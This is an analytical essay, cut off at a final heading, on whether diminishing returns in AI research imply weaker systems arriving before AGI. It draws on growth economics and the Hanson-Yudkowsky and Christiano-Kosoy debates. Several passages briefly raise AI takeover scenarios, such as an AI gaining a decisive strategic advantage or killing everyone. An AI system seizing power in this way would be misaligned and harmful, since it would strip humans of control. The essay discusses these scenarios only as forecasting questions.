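# The Low-Hanging-Fruit Model of AI Progress and Whether It Implies a Gradual Path to AGI

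## What the low-hanging-fruit model claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as skilled people. Much of the planning for its arrival depends on whether systems nearly as capable will exist first, and for how long. If such systems are in use for ten years before AGI, engineers can learn from their failures and governments can write rules based on real cases. If they are in use for only a few weeks, or never exist, AGI's builders will first encounter its problems in AGI itself.

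The low-hanging-fruit model holds that researchers make the easiest improvements in a field first, so later ones take more effort and add less. AI would then advance in many steps that get harder and smaller, and some people conclude that a series of slightly weaker systems must come before AGI. That conclusion goes beyond the model, which describes the effort research requires rather than what machines will be able to do.

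### The orchard and the economics of ideas

Pickers in an orchard start with the apples they can reach from the ground. Later they need ladders, and each basket takes longer to fill. The economist Tyler Cowen popularized the image with a book on economic stagnation, whose subtitle describes America as having eaten "all the low-hanging fruit," but the economic idea behind it is older.

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that evidence from industrialized economies contradicts this, because research effort had risen for decades while growth rates had not. In his modified model, research still drives growth, but the long-run rate depends on outside factors such as population growth. Steady progress then requires ever more researchers.

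Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put numbers on the effect. They treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Across the industries, products and firms studied, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

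Chip density still kept doubling because the number of researchers grew to match. Harder ideas slow a field down only if research effort stops growing fast enough to make up for them. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* disputes the view that Bloom and colleagues' phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" forecasts a slowdown.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats research as picking apples, so the returns to effort can be measured in apples. When humans do all the picking, the share of apples left on the tree after an amount of effort x is e^(−rx), where r is the rate at which they find unpicked apples. If the first year of effort takes half the crop, the second takes a quarter of the original crop and the third an eighth. For the human pickers in this model, every apple is equally hard to get, so returns shrink only because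 fewer apples remain.

In AI, the remaining apples could represent the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard. If each year of effort halves that cost, the yearly saving in dollars shrinks, but the cost falls in a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Chips fit a harsher version of the model, because even the same proportional gain, one more doubling, became more expensive. Someone who says that AI research has diminishing returns could mean either version, and the two give quite different forecasts.

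### Many small innovations or a few large ones

People have argued over whether AI fits this picture since at least 1998. That year, the economist Robin Hanson argued on a mailing list that if half a dozen big insights supplied most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. But programmers needed years of reading and experience, which suggested to Hanson that little insights mattered a great deal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) quoted this in reply and countered with a biologist's work against the theory that evolution consists of many tiny mutations.

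Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject at length on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Their main topic was takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability, or somewhat below it, to far above it. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might get through it in weeks, largely by improving itself, and Hanson thought this very unlikely.

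Early in the exchange, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design," the idea that competitors' results differ more when quality depends more on a few crucial choices. In this report, an advance is any single improvement in method, software or hardware that makes AI systems better or cheaper. Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

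Hanson's main historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and hypertext in 1968, but had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s. In *Friendly Teams*, a post from November 15, 2008, Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights in addition to a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

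In a post of December 7, Hanson quantified the opposing view by supposing twenty deep insights, each of which doubled an AI system's effectiveness and so helped its builders reach the next. Together, they would make the system about a million times as effective. Hanson thought even this "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world. He had also seen no such series of insights in AI research, only "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts."

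Yudkowsky replied in a post the next day, asking how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty." Yudkowsky relied on evidence from biology. A chimpanzee has a quarter of a human's brain volume and, by the post's figure, 95% of a human's DNA, yet it understands far less than 95% of what a human can. On this reading, small differences in brain design made an enormous difference in ability.

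In a comment under the same post, Yudkowsky suggested that general AI mostly doesn't work until all the parts are in place, and then goes through something like the change from chimpanzee to human. This may be the more important idea, and it is separate from lumpiness. Even if every part were small and researchers found them one at a time over decades, the ability could still arrive all at once with the last part.

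Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had much direct evidence. Hanson reasoned from tools, firms, and the state of AI, which was then nowhere near AGI, so it was hard to tell whether the field's great insight was still to come or would never come. Yudkowsky reasoned largely from a single evolutionary transition. Hanson once remarked that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone who hopes for powerful insights has to ask how often they occur and how many AI would need. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question about how often such insights occur.

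Both views persisted into the 2010s. After a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that most AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods more vigorously, and that the biggest recent ones came from combining many small contributions. By contrast, according to notes from a conversation between Hanson and the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy (2016), Open Philanthropy saw some possibility of a much shorter path, in which a few more advances about as significant as deep learning might let researchers solve most or all of the remaining problems.

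In its extreme form, this view holds that a single key insight would supply a large part of what AGI needs. Participants in one online discussion of AI safety considered a deliberately simple model of this kind, in which one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, has the key insight, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Under this model, it is worthwhile to make the whole profession more cautious, since nobody knows who will have the insight.

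One commenter rejected the premise and argued that the technical core of intelligence is inductive inference, which means working out from past data what is likely to come next. Data compression is closely related, because a program that predicts data well needs to store only its errors. The commenter therefore expected progress in AI to look like progress in compression, with some low-hanging fruit at the start and gradually diminishing returns after that. The commenter also pointed to experience with genetic algorithms, programs that improve a design by trial and selection, where improvements become smaller and rarer as a run goes on.

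This is almost exactly the low-hanging-fruit model of AI, and the analogy is somewhat persuasive. But gains in compression have to shrink, because no method can compress data below the information it contains. It is much less clear where the limit is for scientific research or business strategy, or how much a slightly better predictor would help in either. Another participant asked how anyone could be confident that only hard work on existing problems remained, and proposed estimating the chance that zero, one or several key insights were still to come. The commenter then partly conceded the point, saying that induction was the key technology but that AI would need other things too.

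### The argument in five steps

Put together as an argument about AGI, these ideas come to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AGI needs many advances, and no key insight supplies most of them.
2. Researchers find the easiest advances first.
3. Each advance adds only a little to what AI systems can do.
4. Systems that have some of the advances, but not all, already work.
5. Therefore intermediate systems come before AGI.

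An intermediate system is an AI system clearly weaker than AGI, yet general and useful enough to matter and to be studied.

Premise 1 is Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Premise 2 comes from the economics of ideas, and it is most plausible in a crowded field, meaning one with a lot of people and money in it. When thousands of people search at once, they find the easy improvements early, even if nobody knows in advance which ones are easy.

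Premise 3 is a separate claim from premise 2, because how hard an advance is to find and how much it adds are different properties. The advance that adds the most may be the hardest to find. The two premises sound alike, and people who cite the model often treat them as interchangeable, perhaps because the phrase "diminishing returns" covers both.

Premise 4 has no counterpart in the orchard. Half a basket of apples provides half as much food as a full one, but some things, such as bridges, are useless until they are finished. Yudkowsky denies this premise in his remark about missing parts, and someone could agree with him while accepting the other three. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises requires a more formal test than a list can provide.

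The conclusion also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is already true. Cunningham and Shetty describe AI agents that, by early 2026, were improving on the best known solutions to some well-studied optimization problems without human help, but then stopped making progress and left the deeper ideas to people. Such agents matter, and researchers study them closely. On the strong reading, the series of systems continues up to AGI, with no wide gap between AGI and the best system before it. People still dispute this reading, and it leaves open how long the series lasts.

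### Jumps, rates and calendar time

People debating the strong reading often confuse a jump in the trend, a high rate of progress and a short calendar time.

A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that moves a measure far above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If scores on a test have been rising by 5 points a year and a new system raises them by 50, the size of the jump is ten years.

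The rate of progress is how steeply the measure rises. Scores that gain 5 points in one year, then 10, then 20, then 40 follow a smooth curve, even though the fourth year's gain is larger than the first three combined. World economic output has grown in roughly this way. A single accelerating curve fits the whole record fairly well, although the industrial revolution looks like a sudden jump on a chart of ten thousand years.

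Calendar time is the number of weeks or years between two levels of ability, for example between the first AI that can do a third of a researcher's work and AGI. This time can be short without any sudden jump in ability, if progress is fast enough. A jump equal to ten years of progress can also happen in a slow-moving field that is still decades from AGI.

The difference matters for anyone hoping to learn from intermediate systems. If the jump in capability is large enough, nobody ever builds them. If the rate of progress is high, they exist, but better ones quickly replace them. Calendar time determines whether a safety team can finish an experiment, or a legislature can pass a law, while a given system is still the best available. A long timeline has its own risk, because people may get used to each small change and never treat any of them as a warning.

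The common term "hard takeoff" is confusing because it can mean either a jump that ends in AGI or a burst of progress that begins there. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* calls the first "sudden emergence," a term it credits to Ben Garfinkel, and describes it as a leap from mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones. It calls the second an "explosive aftermath." The five-step argument, if it works, rules out sudden emergence but has no bearing on whether an explosive aftermath follows AGI.

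The main positions on the path to AGI differ on these points. Some people, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, think weaker systems will come first, and expect AI only somewhat short of AGI to change the world substantially before AGI exists. Others think the last step could be large, because one missing part or key insight may turn AI of limited use into AGI with little in between. A third group thinks progress will be continuous but fast. They expect the intermediate systems to appear in order, but within a short time, because AI will itself contribute to research.

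## When picking the easiest advances first gives a gradual path

The evidence that ideas get harder to find does not establish whether slightly weaker systems will come before AGI. The four small models below, which use made-up numbers, illustrate why. In all four, researchers make the easiest advances first, but the path to AGI is different in each.

### Four worked cases

In Case A, which is probably what most people picture, AGI needs 40 advances, and each makes AI systems 15% better on some measure of ability. The gains multiply, so AGI is 1.15^40, or about 268 times, as good as the starting system. After 20 advances, the system is about 16 times as good as the starting one. Ability never jumps along the way. If the field makes four advances a year, a system about half as good as AGI exists fifteen months before AGI, and one 13% weaker exists three months before.

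The order of the advances doesn't affect this result, because all 40 are the same size. But taking the easiest first does affect the pace. Suppose each advance takes 5% more effort than the one before it, while the field's yearly effort stays constant. The last advance then takes nearly seven times as long as the first, and the second 20 advances take up about 73% of the whole period. This would help people studying intermediate systems, since the strongest of these systems would stay in use longest. But if the field's yearly effort also grows by 5% with each advance, every advance takes the same amount of time.

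Case B has the same number of advances and the same total gain as case A, but one advance makes systems 50 times better and the other 39 add about 4.4% each. If the large advance comes first, progress after it is slow and even smoother than in case A. If it comes last, the best system before AGI is only about 5.4 times as good as the first system, while AGI is 268 times as good as the first. This is a 23-year jump, since the same gain would have taken about that long at four small advances a year.

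The low-hanging-fruit model orders advances by difficulty, not size, so it doesn't determine when the large advance comes. If difficulty and size are unrelated, the large advance is equally likely to be in any of the 40 places, with a one in four chance of being among the last ten. There is some reason to expect it earlier, because people search hardest for whatever they think will matter most, and there may be more ways to stumble on a powerful idea than on a minor one. A crowded field should therefore have few large advances left, but any that remain were missed because they are hard to find, so they will tend to come late.

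Case C is a numerical version of Yudkowsky's remark about missing parts. An ability needs all five of its parts to work at all. Researchers find one part every two years, starting with the easiest. The ability stays at zero for almost ten years, and then it is complete. The work is incremental, but no useful intermediate system appears.

The wiki article *Missing gear for intelligence* calls a small but decisive final piece a "missing gear." It also describes a looser version, "payoff thresholds," which assumes nothing about the final piece. An AI system might be useless for AI research until it reaches some level of ability, then suddenly become helpful because it can automate one particular part of the work.

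Case C is possible in engineering but probably rare. The article quotes a remark that a missing gear can't literally occur in evolution, presumably because every ancestor of a living animal had to function. Engineers can work from a plan and build something that is useless until it is finished, such as a bridge, but companies seldom pay for eight years of parts that do nothing. They are more likely to pay if each part has another use, in which case the parts will appear in other products along the way. People would then see weaker systems of some sort, though none with the ability in question.

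Case D is a task of 100 steps in which a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is the reliability of one step raised to the 100th power.

| Reliability of each step | Success on the 100-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If p is the reliability of a step and s is the required success rate, the longest feasible task has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For that length to keep doubling from a single step, reliability has to rise from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2, so someone looking at short tests would see a field running out of easy advances, even though the same advances produce regular exponential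 growth in task length.

Case D rises steeply but without a jump. If researchers halve the error rate every year, starting from 5% per step, success on the 100-step task goes from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over four years. A customer who tried the system only at the start and end of that period would think the ability had appeared suddenly. A task ten times as long goes through nearly the same rise a little over three years later, and shorter tasks went through it earlier. The length of task that AI can do therefore appears to grow gradually, even though progress on any single task looks sudden.

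The arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently, that reliability stays constant, and that the AI never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that reliability can fall during a task. They tested language models on a very simple one, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but when they had to answer without working through the problem first, even the best fell below 50% success within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were working from included their own earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned at length before answering didn't have this problem.

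Research on longer and more realistic tasks has also moved away from assuming a constant failure rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant rate fitted data from METR, an organization that tests AI agents, reasonably well. Under a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and each extra "nine" of reliability (99.9% instead of 99%, for example) divides the length of task an agent can handle by ten. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls during a task.

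Even that may be more than the data can support. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that the models did worse on the same opening steps when the task required twice as many steps. These corrections change the exact numbers in case D but not its main feature, which is that on a long task, a small change in the reliability of each step causes a large change in the chance of finishing.

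### Three further conditions

All four cases have easiest-first order, so something else must decide whether the path is gradual. There are three further conditions.

For the path to be gradual, no late advance can be very large. An enormous early advance, as in one version of case B, still leaves a gradual path after it. In case A, a late advance that doubled ability would skip about fifteen months of ordinary progress, which would be awkward for a safety team but much less serious than skipping 23 years.

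A gradual path also requires that each advance improve the system, whatever else is still missing. This holds in case A, where gains multiply, but not in case C, where the first four parts improve nothing until the fifth is added.

Finally, partial systems must be useful. A system can have a measurable share of an ability and still be of no use to anyone. Suppose the agent in case D, which finishes 37% of its tasks, writes software, and automatic tests easily catch its failures. Many people will want it, and engineers will learn a great deal from how it fails. But nobody would use an agent with that success rate to land a passenger aircraft outside a simulator. Whether an intermediate system gets used therefore depends partly on how hard its work is to check and how much harm its mistakes do, and neither is a property of the AI.

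People usually cite the easiest-first premise of the five-step argument, but it mainly affects the pace of progress. The other three premises rule out a late jump. The path may well be gradual, but the evidence for that has to come from the sizes of advances and how they combine.

### When an advance opens a new orchard

In all four cases the list of advances is fixed from the start, but in real research an advance sometimes opens a new line of work where all the easy gains are still available. Those gains come in a burst, and progress slows again once they are gone. So the low-hanging-fruit model can be an argument for uneven progress if people apply it to each line of work separately.

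A commenter argued roughly this in early 2021, under Daniel Kokotajlo's forum post *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one group to take over the world.) In the commenter's view, many capabilities compete for the same people and money, and each has its own supply of ideas, which get harder to find as they run out. Nobody pursues all these capabilities successfully at once, so one may be missing or stagnant for years, become very good soon after someone makes a real start on it, and then level off.

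Kokotajlo partly agreed, but replied that anything as big as taking over the world probably requires many different capabilities. By the law of large numbers, the jumps in each might average out into smooth progress overall. Kokotajlo wasn't sure of this, and said it was important to model.

The reply depends heavily on the number of separate capabilities. Suppose there are 100, and each has its burst in a random year of one decade. A typical year then has ten bursts, give or take three, so the total rises fairly smoothly. With only four capabilities, about two years out of three have no bursts.

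Even with 100 capabilities, bursts of progress won't average out if they have a common cause. One new training method might improve 60 capabilities in the same year. Averaging is also misleading because AGI needs all 100 capabilities, so it has to wait for whichever comes last. This matters fairly little if the last one is a specialty, because a system with the other 99 would be an extremely useful intermediate system. It matters much more if, as in case C, the last one is something like the ability to learn from experience, which many of the others might need before they are of much use.

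Recent AI has had at least one burst like this. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI checked four measures of ability for a change in trend around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On three measures, two separate trends fit the data best, with reasoning models starting with a one-off gain and then improving about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

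The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can train on the results. This fits the commenter's picture of bursts in particular capabilities, and also the worry about common causes, since one change in method sped up all three. Epoch AI adds that "reasoning" is a loose label for that change, because at about the same time companies were also using more computing power on each answer and doing more training by trial and error.

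*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) turns the idea of successive orchards into a formal model. It calculates overall ability by multiplying the contributions of several technologies, such as the base model and the reasoning added to it. Each contribution follows an S-curve, growing fast at first and then leveling off. With four technologies whose midpoints are evenly spaced, the product initially grows at four times the rate of a single one. Each time a technology passes its midpoint, the product's growth rate falls by about a quarter of its original value, and growth stops after the last one. The curve has no jumps and looks roughly exponential for a long time, even though every technology behind it is approaching a plateau. To keep up exponential growth, researchers have to open new lines of work as fast as they exhaust old ones.

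The model has done less well as a forecast. When Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to METR's data on task length, its midpoint fell in June 2025, which suggested that progress might soon level off. Two months after they published, Epoch AI reported that progress on the same measure had sped up. Ge and colleagues had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast, and the model still helps explain how a series of bursts can add up to a smooth total. But it gives no way to predict whether another line of work will open or how good it will be.

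### Ideas as random draws

The discussion so far has assumed that some advances are easier to find than others. In one economic model, progress gets harder even though all ideas are equally hard to find. The model shows fairly precisely what determines the size of late advances.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, set out to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, researchers draw ideas at random from a distribution of possible techniques, most of them poor. An idea counts as an improvement only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product.

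The working-paper version, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, derives how often this happens. The second idea is equally likely to be better or worse than the first, so its chance of being an improvement is 1/2. Any of the first hundred ideas is equally likely to be the best of them, so the hundredth has a chance of 1/100. The expected number of improvements after I ideas is

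1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I ≈ ln(I) + 0.58

Ten ideas produce about 3 improvements, a thousand produce about 7.5, and a million produce about 14. The search slows this much only because each new idea has to beat the best one so far. The result holds for any continuous distribution of quality.

The size of the improvements depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how common extremely good ideas are. Kortum used a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail. If the poorest idea has quality 1, the chance that an idea has a quality above q is q^(−θ), where a smaller θ means more very good ideas. The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* shows that the average improvement is then 1/(θ − 1), whatever the current level of technology. With θ = 3, the average improvement is 50%. One improvement in eight more than doubles quality, and one in a thousand multiplies it by more than ten.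 These odds are the same for the first improvement and the fiftieth. Improvements get rarer but don't get smaller on average, so the late large advance of case B is always possible.

In an exponential distribution, by contrast, which has a thin tail, each improvement adds the same amount on average, so the percentage gain falls as quality rises. If the average improvement is 1 unit, it doubles the quality of the best idea when that quality is 1 unit, but adds only 10% when it is 10 units. If quality has a ceiling and all values below it are equally likely, each improvement closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling on average. This last case is very close to what people have in mind when they infer a gradual path from the low-hanging-fruit model.

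Improvements become rarer at exactly the same rate in all of these versions, so we can't infer how large the next advance will be from the rising research effort each one takes. We would have to look at the sizes themselves. This is a stronger form of the point from case B. Kortum noted that estimates of how much productivity responds to past research generally imply a θ above ten. In the model, the average improvement is then smaller than about 11%, and a tenfold improvement is rarer than one in ten billion. But these estimates come from ordinary industries, and AI may have a fatter tail.

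Some indirect evidence also suggests that ideas are small. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats new ideas as combinations of existing ingredients. N ingredients allow 2^N possible recipes, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the number of recipes to draw from grows vastly faster. Steady exponential growth is then possible even with a thin tail, as long as the number of small improvements keeps rising. In Kortum's version, improvements are larger, so a constant flow of them is enough. Jones found that yearly counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially, which supports the thin tail. However, patent counts are a crude measure, and Kortum had found little trend in domestic patenting up to 1990. For AI, measuring individual advances directly would be a better test.

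In Kortum's model, the economy grows smoothly even with a fat tail, because it contains an endless range of products, and large and small steps "average out across varieties." This is the same reasoning as in Kokotajlo's reply, and it has the same limit, since progress in any single product is still uneven. The averaging should work fairly well if AGI is like an economy, made up of thousands of separate skills, but it won't help if AGI is more like one product.

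The search model can also allow the distribution of possible advances to change. In the simplest version, where the distribution is fixed and the number of researchers is constant, growth eventually dies out. An older model by Evenson and Kislev (1976) distinguishes applied research, which searches a given distribution, from basic research, which shifts it. Applied research is more productive when the technology in use is far behind what basic science has made possible.

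The formula in the teaching note shows how sharp the effect could be. Suppose θ is 3 and the current technique is ten times as good as the poorest possible idea. Then only one new idea in a thousand is an improvement. If a basic discovery makes every new idea twice as good, one in 125 is an improvement, so the same researchers succeed eight times as often. As they adopt the better ideas, the standard rises and their success rate falls back. The burst would be shorter in calendar time if AI systems also searched for ideas, even if they could find only the easier ones.

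Kortum left shifts of this kind to future research in the 1994 paper. In the teaching note, the distribution improves smoothly, in step with the technology in use. Progress stays even if shifts are small and frequent. A rare, large shift could come at any point, including shortly before AGI, and having made earlier advances in order of difficulty would not help researchers predict it.

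## The case that weaker systems will come first

People who expect a gradual path to AGI can accept that a large advance might come late. Their case depends mostly on economics. If something is valuable, someone will usually build a worse version of it first, and even a worse version of AGI would change the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist case from Hanson. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

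Christiano dropped much of Hanson's reasoning. Hanson had stressed that AI would be messy and have a great many parts. Christiano disagreed with many of these more detailed claims and thought they distracted from the strongest argument, which doesn't depend on them.

### A slightly worse version of AGI

Christiano argues that weaker systems will come first because "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" than a good one, and a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. If a company could finish AGI in a certain year, that company or a rival could have finished a slower, less reliable or more expensive system a year earlier. If that system would still have been worth trillions of dollars, it is hard to see why everyone would have waited. The same reasoning applies to the year before that, and so on back to systems that are only mildly useful.

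Christiano also made this argument in terms of investment. If someone can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train a less powerful AI that could transform the world, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

This argument assumes less than the five-step one, because it doesn't require AGI to consist of many small advances. Even if one key insight supplied most of what AGI needs, the first attempts to use it would probably be clumsy, and people would see those before better versions. Christiano thinks the argument has a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But there were excellent physical reasons to expect nuclear weapons to be a sudden change, and he has found no comparably strong reasons for AI.

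In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano described the expected approach to AGI as a sum of human work and AI work in which the AI part grows faster. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, rising by 5% annually, while AI produces 1 unit and doubles every year. The total grows by about 6% in the first year, 11% in the fourth, 36% in the seventh and 78% in the tenth. AI overtakes the humans during the eighth year, but nothing special happens then, because AI was already contributing almost as much as they were. Adding the two is a simplification. If AI could do only some kinds of research and needed humans for the rest, the human part would limit the total for longer.

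Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff," which is a confusing name because it ends with explosive growth. Most people in the debate expect such growth eventually and disagree about how much AI will change the world beforehand. On Christiano's view, the effects start earlier relative to AGI, so people will make decisions about AGI in a world that is already changing very fast. In the opposite view, as he described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. This description didn't match Yudkowsky's view. He expected fairly normal growth until an AI killed everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth.

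### A test based on world output

To make the disagreement precise, Christiano proposed a test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, any growing economy would pass. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes annual growth of about 19%.

If the growth rate starts at 3% and doubles every year, the economy passes the test. It grows by 6%, 12%, 24% and 48% in successive years, which more than doubles output before the first one-year doubling begins. If the growth rate instead rises tenfold every year, from 3% to 30% to 300%, the economy fails because output grows by only 42% in the four years before growth reaches 300%. It fails even though growth spends a year at 30% and no single advance has to cause a jump, so the test measures the pace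 of change more than its smoothness.

The standard is also less extreme than Christiano first thought. He chose it believing it was faster than anything in history, but AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, found at least one likely precedent. World output appears to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without first doubling over a period four times as long, and most likely did the same between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Christiano conceded the mistake, though he was skeptical of the numbers. Figures for such early dates come largely from population estimates and an assumption that output per person barely changed.

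Christiano was far from certain of his view. In another online discussion, he put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at about 30%, and the chance of something like the more extreme outcome Yudkowsky expects at 10% to 20%.

The test also depends on how quickly businesses and governments adopt AI. Weaker systems could arrive first, each a little better than the last, and still have too little time to spread through the economy. If the first one-year doubling began at the end of 2030, passing the test would require world output to grow by about 19% a year from the end of 2026. Kokotajlo has argued, partly for similar reasons, that economic growth is overrated as a measure of takeoff. A failed test would therefore show only that intermediate systems did not have a large enough economic effect for long enough, not that they never existed.

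### Why cheap gains don't lie unused

The first premise depends on people building the worse version when they can, and Christiano expects them to because of competition. If something is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it and try many approaches. In fields with heavy spending, most progress is gradual by most measures. A small team can leap ahead in a neglected field because nobody has looked for the easy improvements. Christiano expected AI to be a crowded field by the time it mattered most, with trillions of dollars already spent on research, so a newcomer would have to beat everything that research had produced.

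The low-hanging-fruit model supports this part of the case. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an example about hardware. If more computing power reliably brings outsized gains, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it before they get close to AGI. It would be surprising if they left such an easy improvement until the end, unless the opportunity itself appeared suddenly. This is a reason to doubt that AI will leap ahead when developers give it much more computing power, as some people expect.

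AI Impacts makes a similar point about copying. All software is easy to copy, so a new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. After someone has built one AGI, running thousands more also takes little extra effort, which looks like a sudden change in the world's supply of intelligence. But copying can only increase the effect of a gap that already exists between the AGI and the systems it replaces.

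*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains how jumps in progress might even out in a large field. Researchers divide the work into many smaller problems. If progress on one problem can substitute for progress on another, the jumps tend to average out, as in Kokotajlo's reply about separate capabilities. If all the problems must be solved, a jump in one achieves little because the others still hold the system back. According to the paper, researchers also pick the low-hanging fruit first, so it gets harder to find a key insight that would cause a jump even within a single problem.

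The last two points are weaker than the first. All the other parts may become useful at once when the final missing part is added, as in case C, and an advance that is hard to find can still be large, as in case B.

Another objection is that steady technical progress can suddenly change how much a technology is worth. A slightly better boat, for example, may be the first able to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 meters per second than at just under, while extra speed is otherwise worth little. Current guns manage 100 m/s. Manufacturers could charge a hundred times as much for a 500 m/s gun, so they would make it even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. The first such guns would therefore be much better but also much more expensive, and buyers would see no huge jump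 in value for money.

If an ordinary gun is worth $500, the fast one is worth $50,000. Someone will sell it as soon as they can make it for $49,000, long before it becomes cheap. Buyers gain very little at first and more as the cost falls.

AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Its one real example is nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. The argument also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. Nobody would spend so much to reach 500 m/s without knowing that it was special, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

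Even if the argument works, it offers little to people who want to study intermediate systems. Gun speed still jumps from 100 to 500 m/s, and there may never be a market for a 300 m/s gun. Competition makes value for money rise more smoothly, but safety researchers care at least as much about what the system can do.

### Where a field begins and ends

In an exchange with Christiano, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the competition argument's predictions depend heavily on where one draws the border of a field. When the Wright brothers began work, few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Someone who had predicted smooth progress in flight could say afterward that the brothers had worked in an uncrowded field.

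Kosoy imagined a defender of the theory making the same excuse after a sudden takeoff. In this scenario, a small group invents "Technology X," which leads to extremely powerful AI. The defender says the theory still holds because AI was a crowded field but Technology X wasn't. If the theory is compatible with this outcome, it can't rule it out in advance.

She also questioned the direction of cause and effect. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts a lot of people because ordinary researchers can contribute and the work pays, while a field that depends on a few large ideas stays small. If so, the number of people working in AI would be evidence that small improvements are available today, but only weak evidence that no large idea remains.

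Christiano replied that he didn't deny that new technologies appear, but that a new technology is usually worse than the old one at first and takes work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it has overtaken the old one. In a big field, people usually notice and invest heavily well before then, as he thought they had with solar power, digital computers and early cars. Progress in the two technologies then follows smooth curves that cross, and an observer can see the crossing coming. When a technology does seem to appear suddenly, it is usually because a large private project has kept quiet about it, so its own staff saw gradual progress that outsiders missed.

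How much warning this gives depends on how fast the new technology improves. Suppose it starts out a tenth as good as the old one, which improves by 10% a year. If the new one improves by 60% a year, it overtakes the old one in about six years. If it improves tenfold a year, it takes about one year, and if it doubles every month, less than four months. Christiano's reply holds in all three cases, but only the first leaves much time to prepare.

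Kosoy agreed that new ideas often change the slope of progress without causing an immediate jump, because turning an idea into a working product involves a lot of detailed work. But she expected that work to take less time in software than elsewhere, and even less for a dangerous AI, which wouldn't need a polished interface or to be integrated into a business. She also agreed that progress over the next year should be fairly predictable, but wouldn't have been very surprised by a Technology X within a decade. Christiano's view was broadly similar. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, and somewhat unlikely within five.

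### What weaker systems are good for

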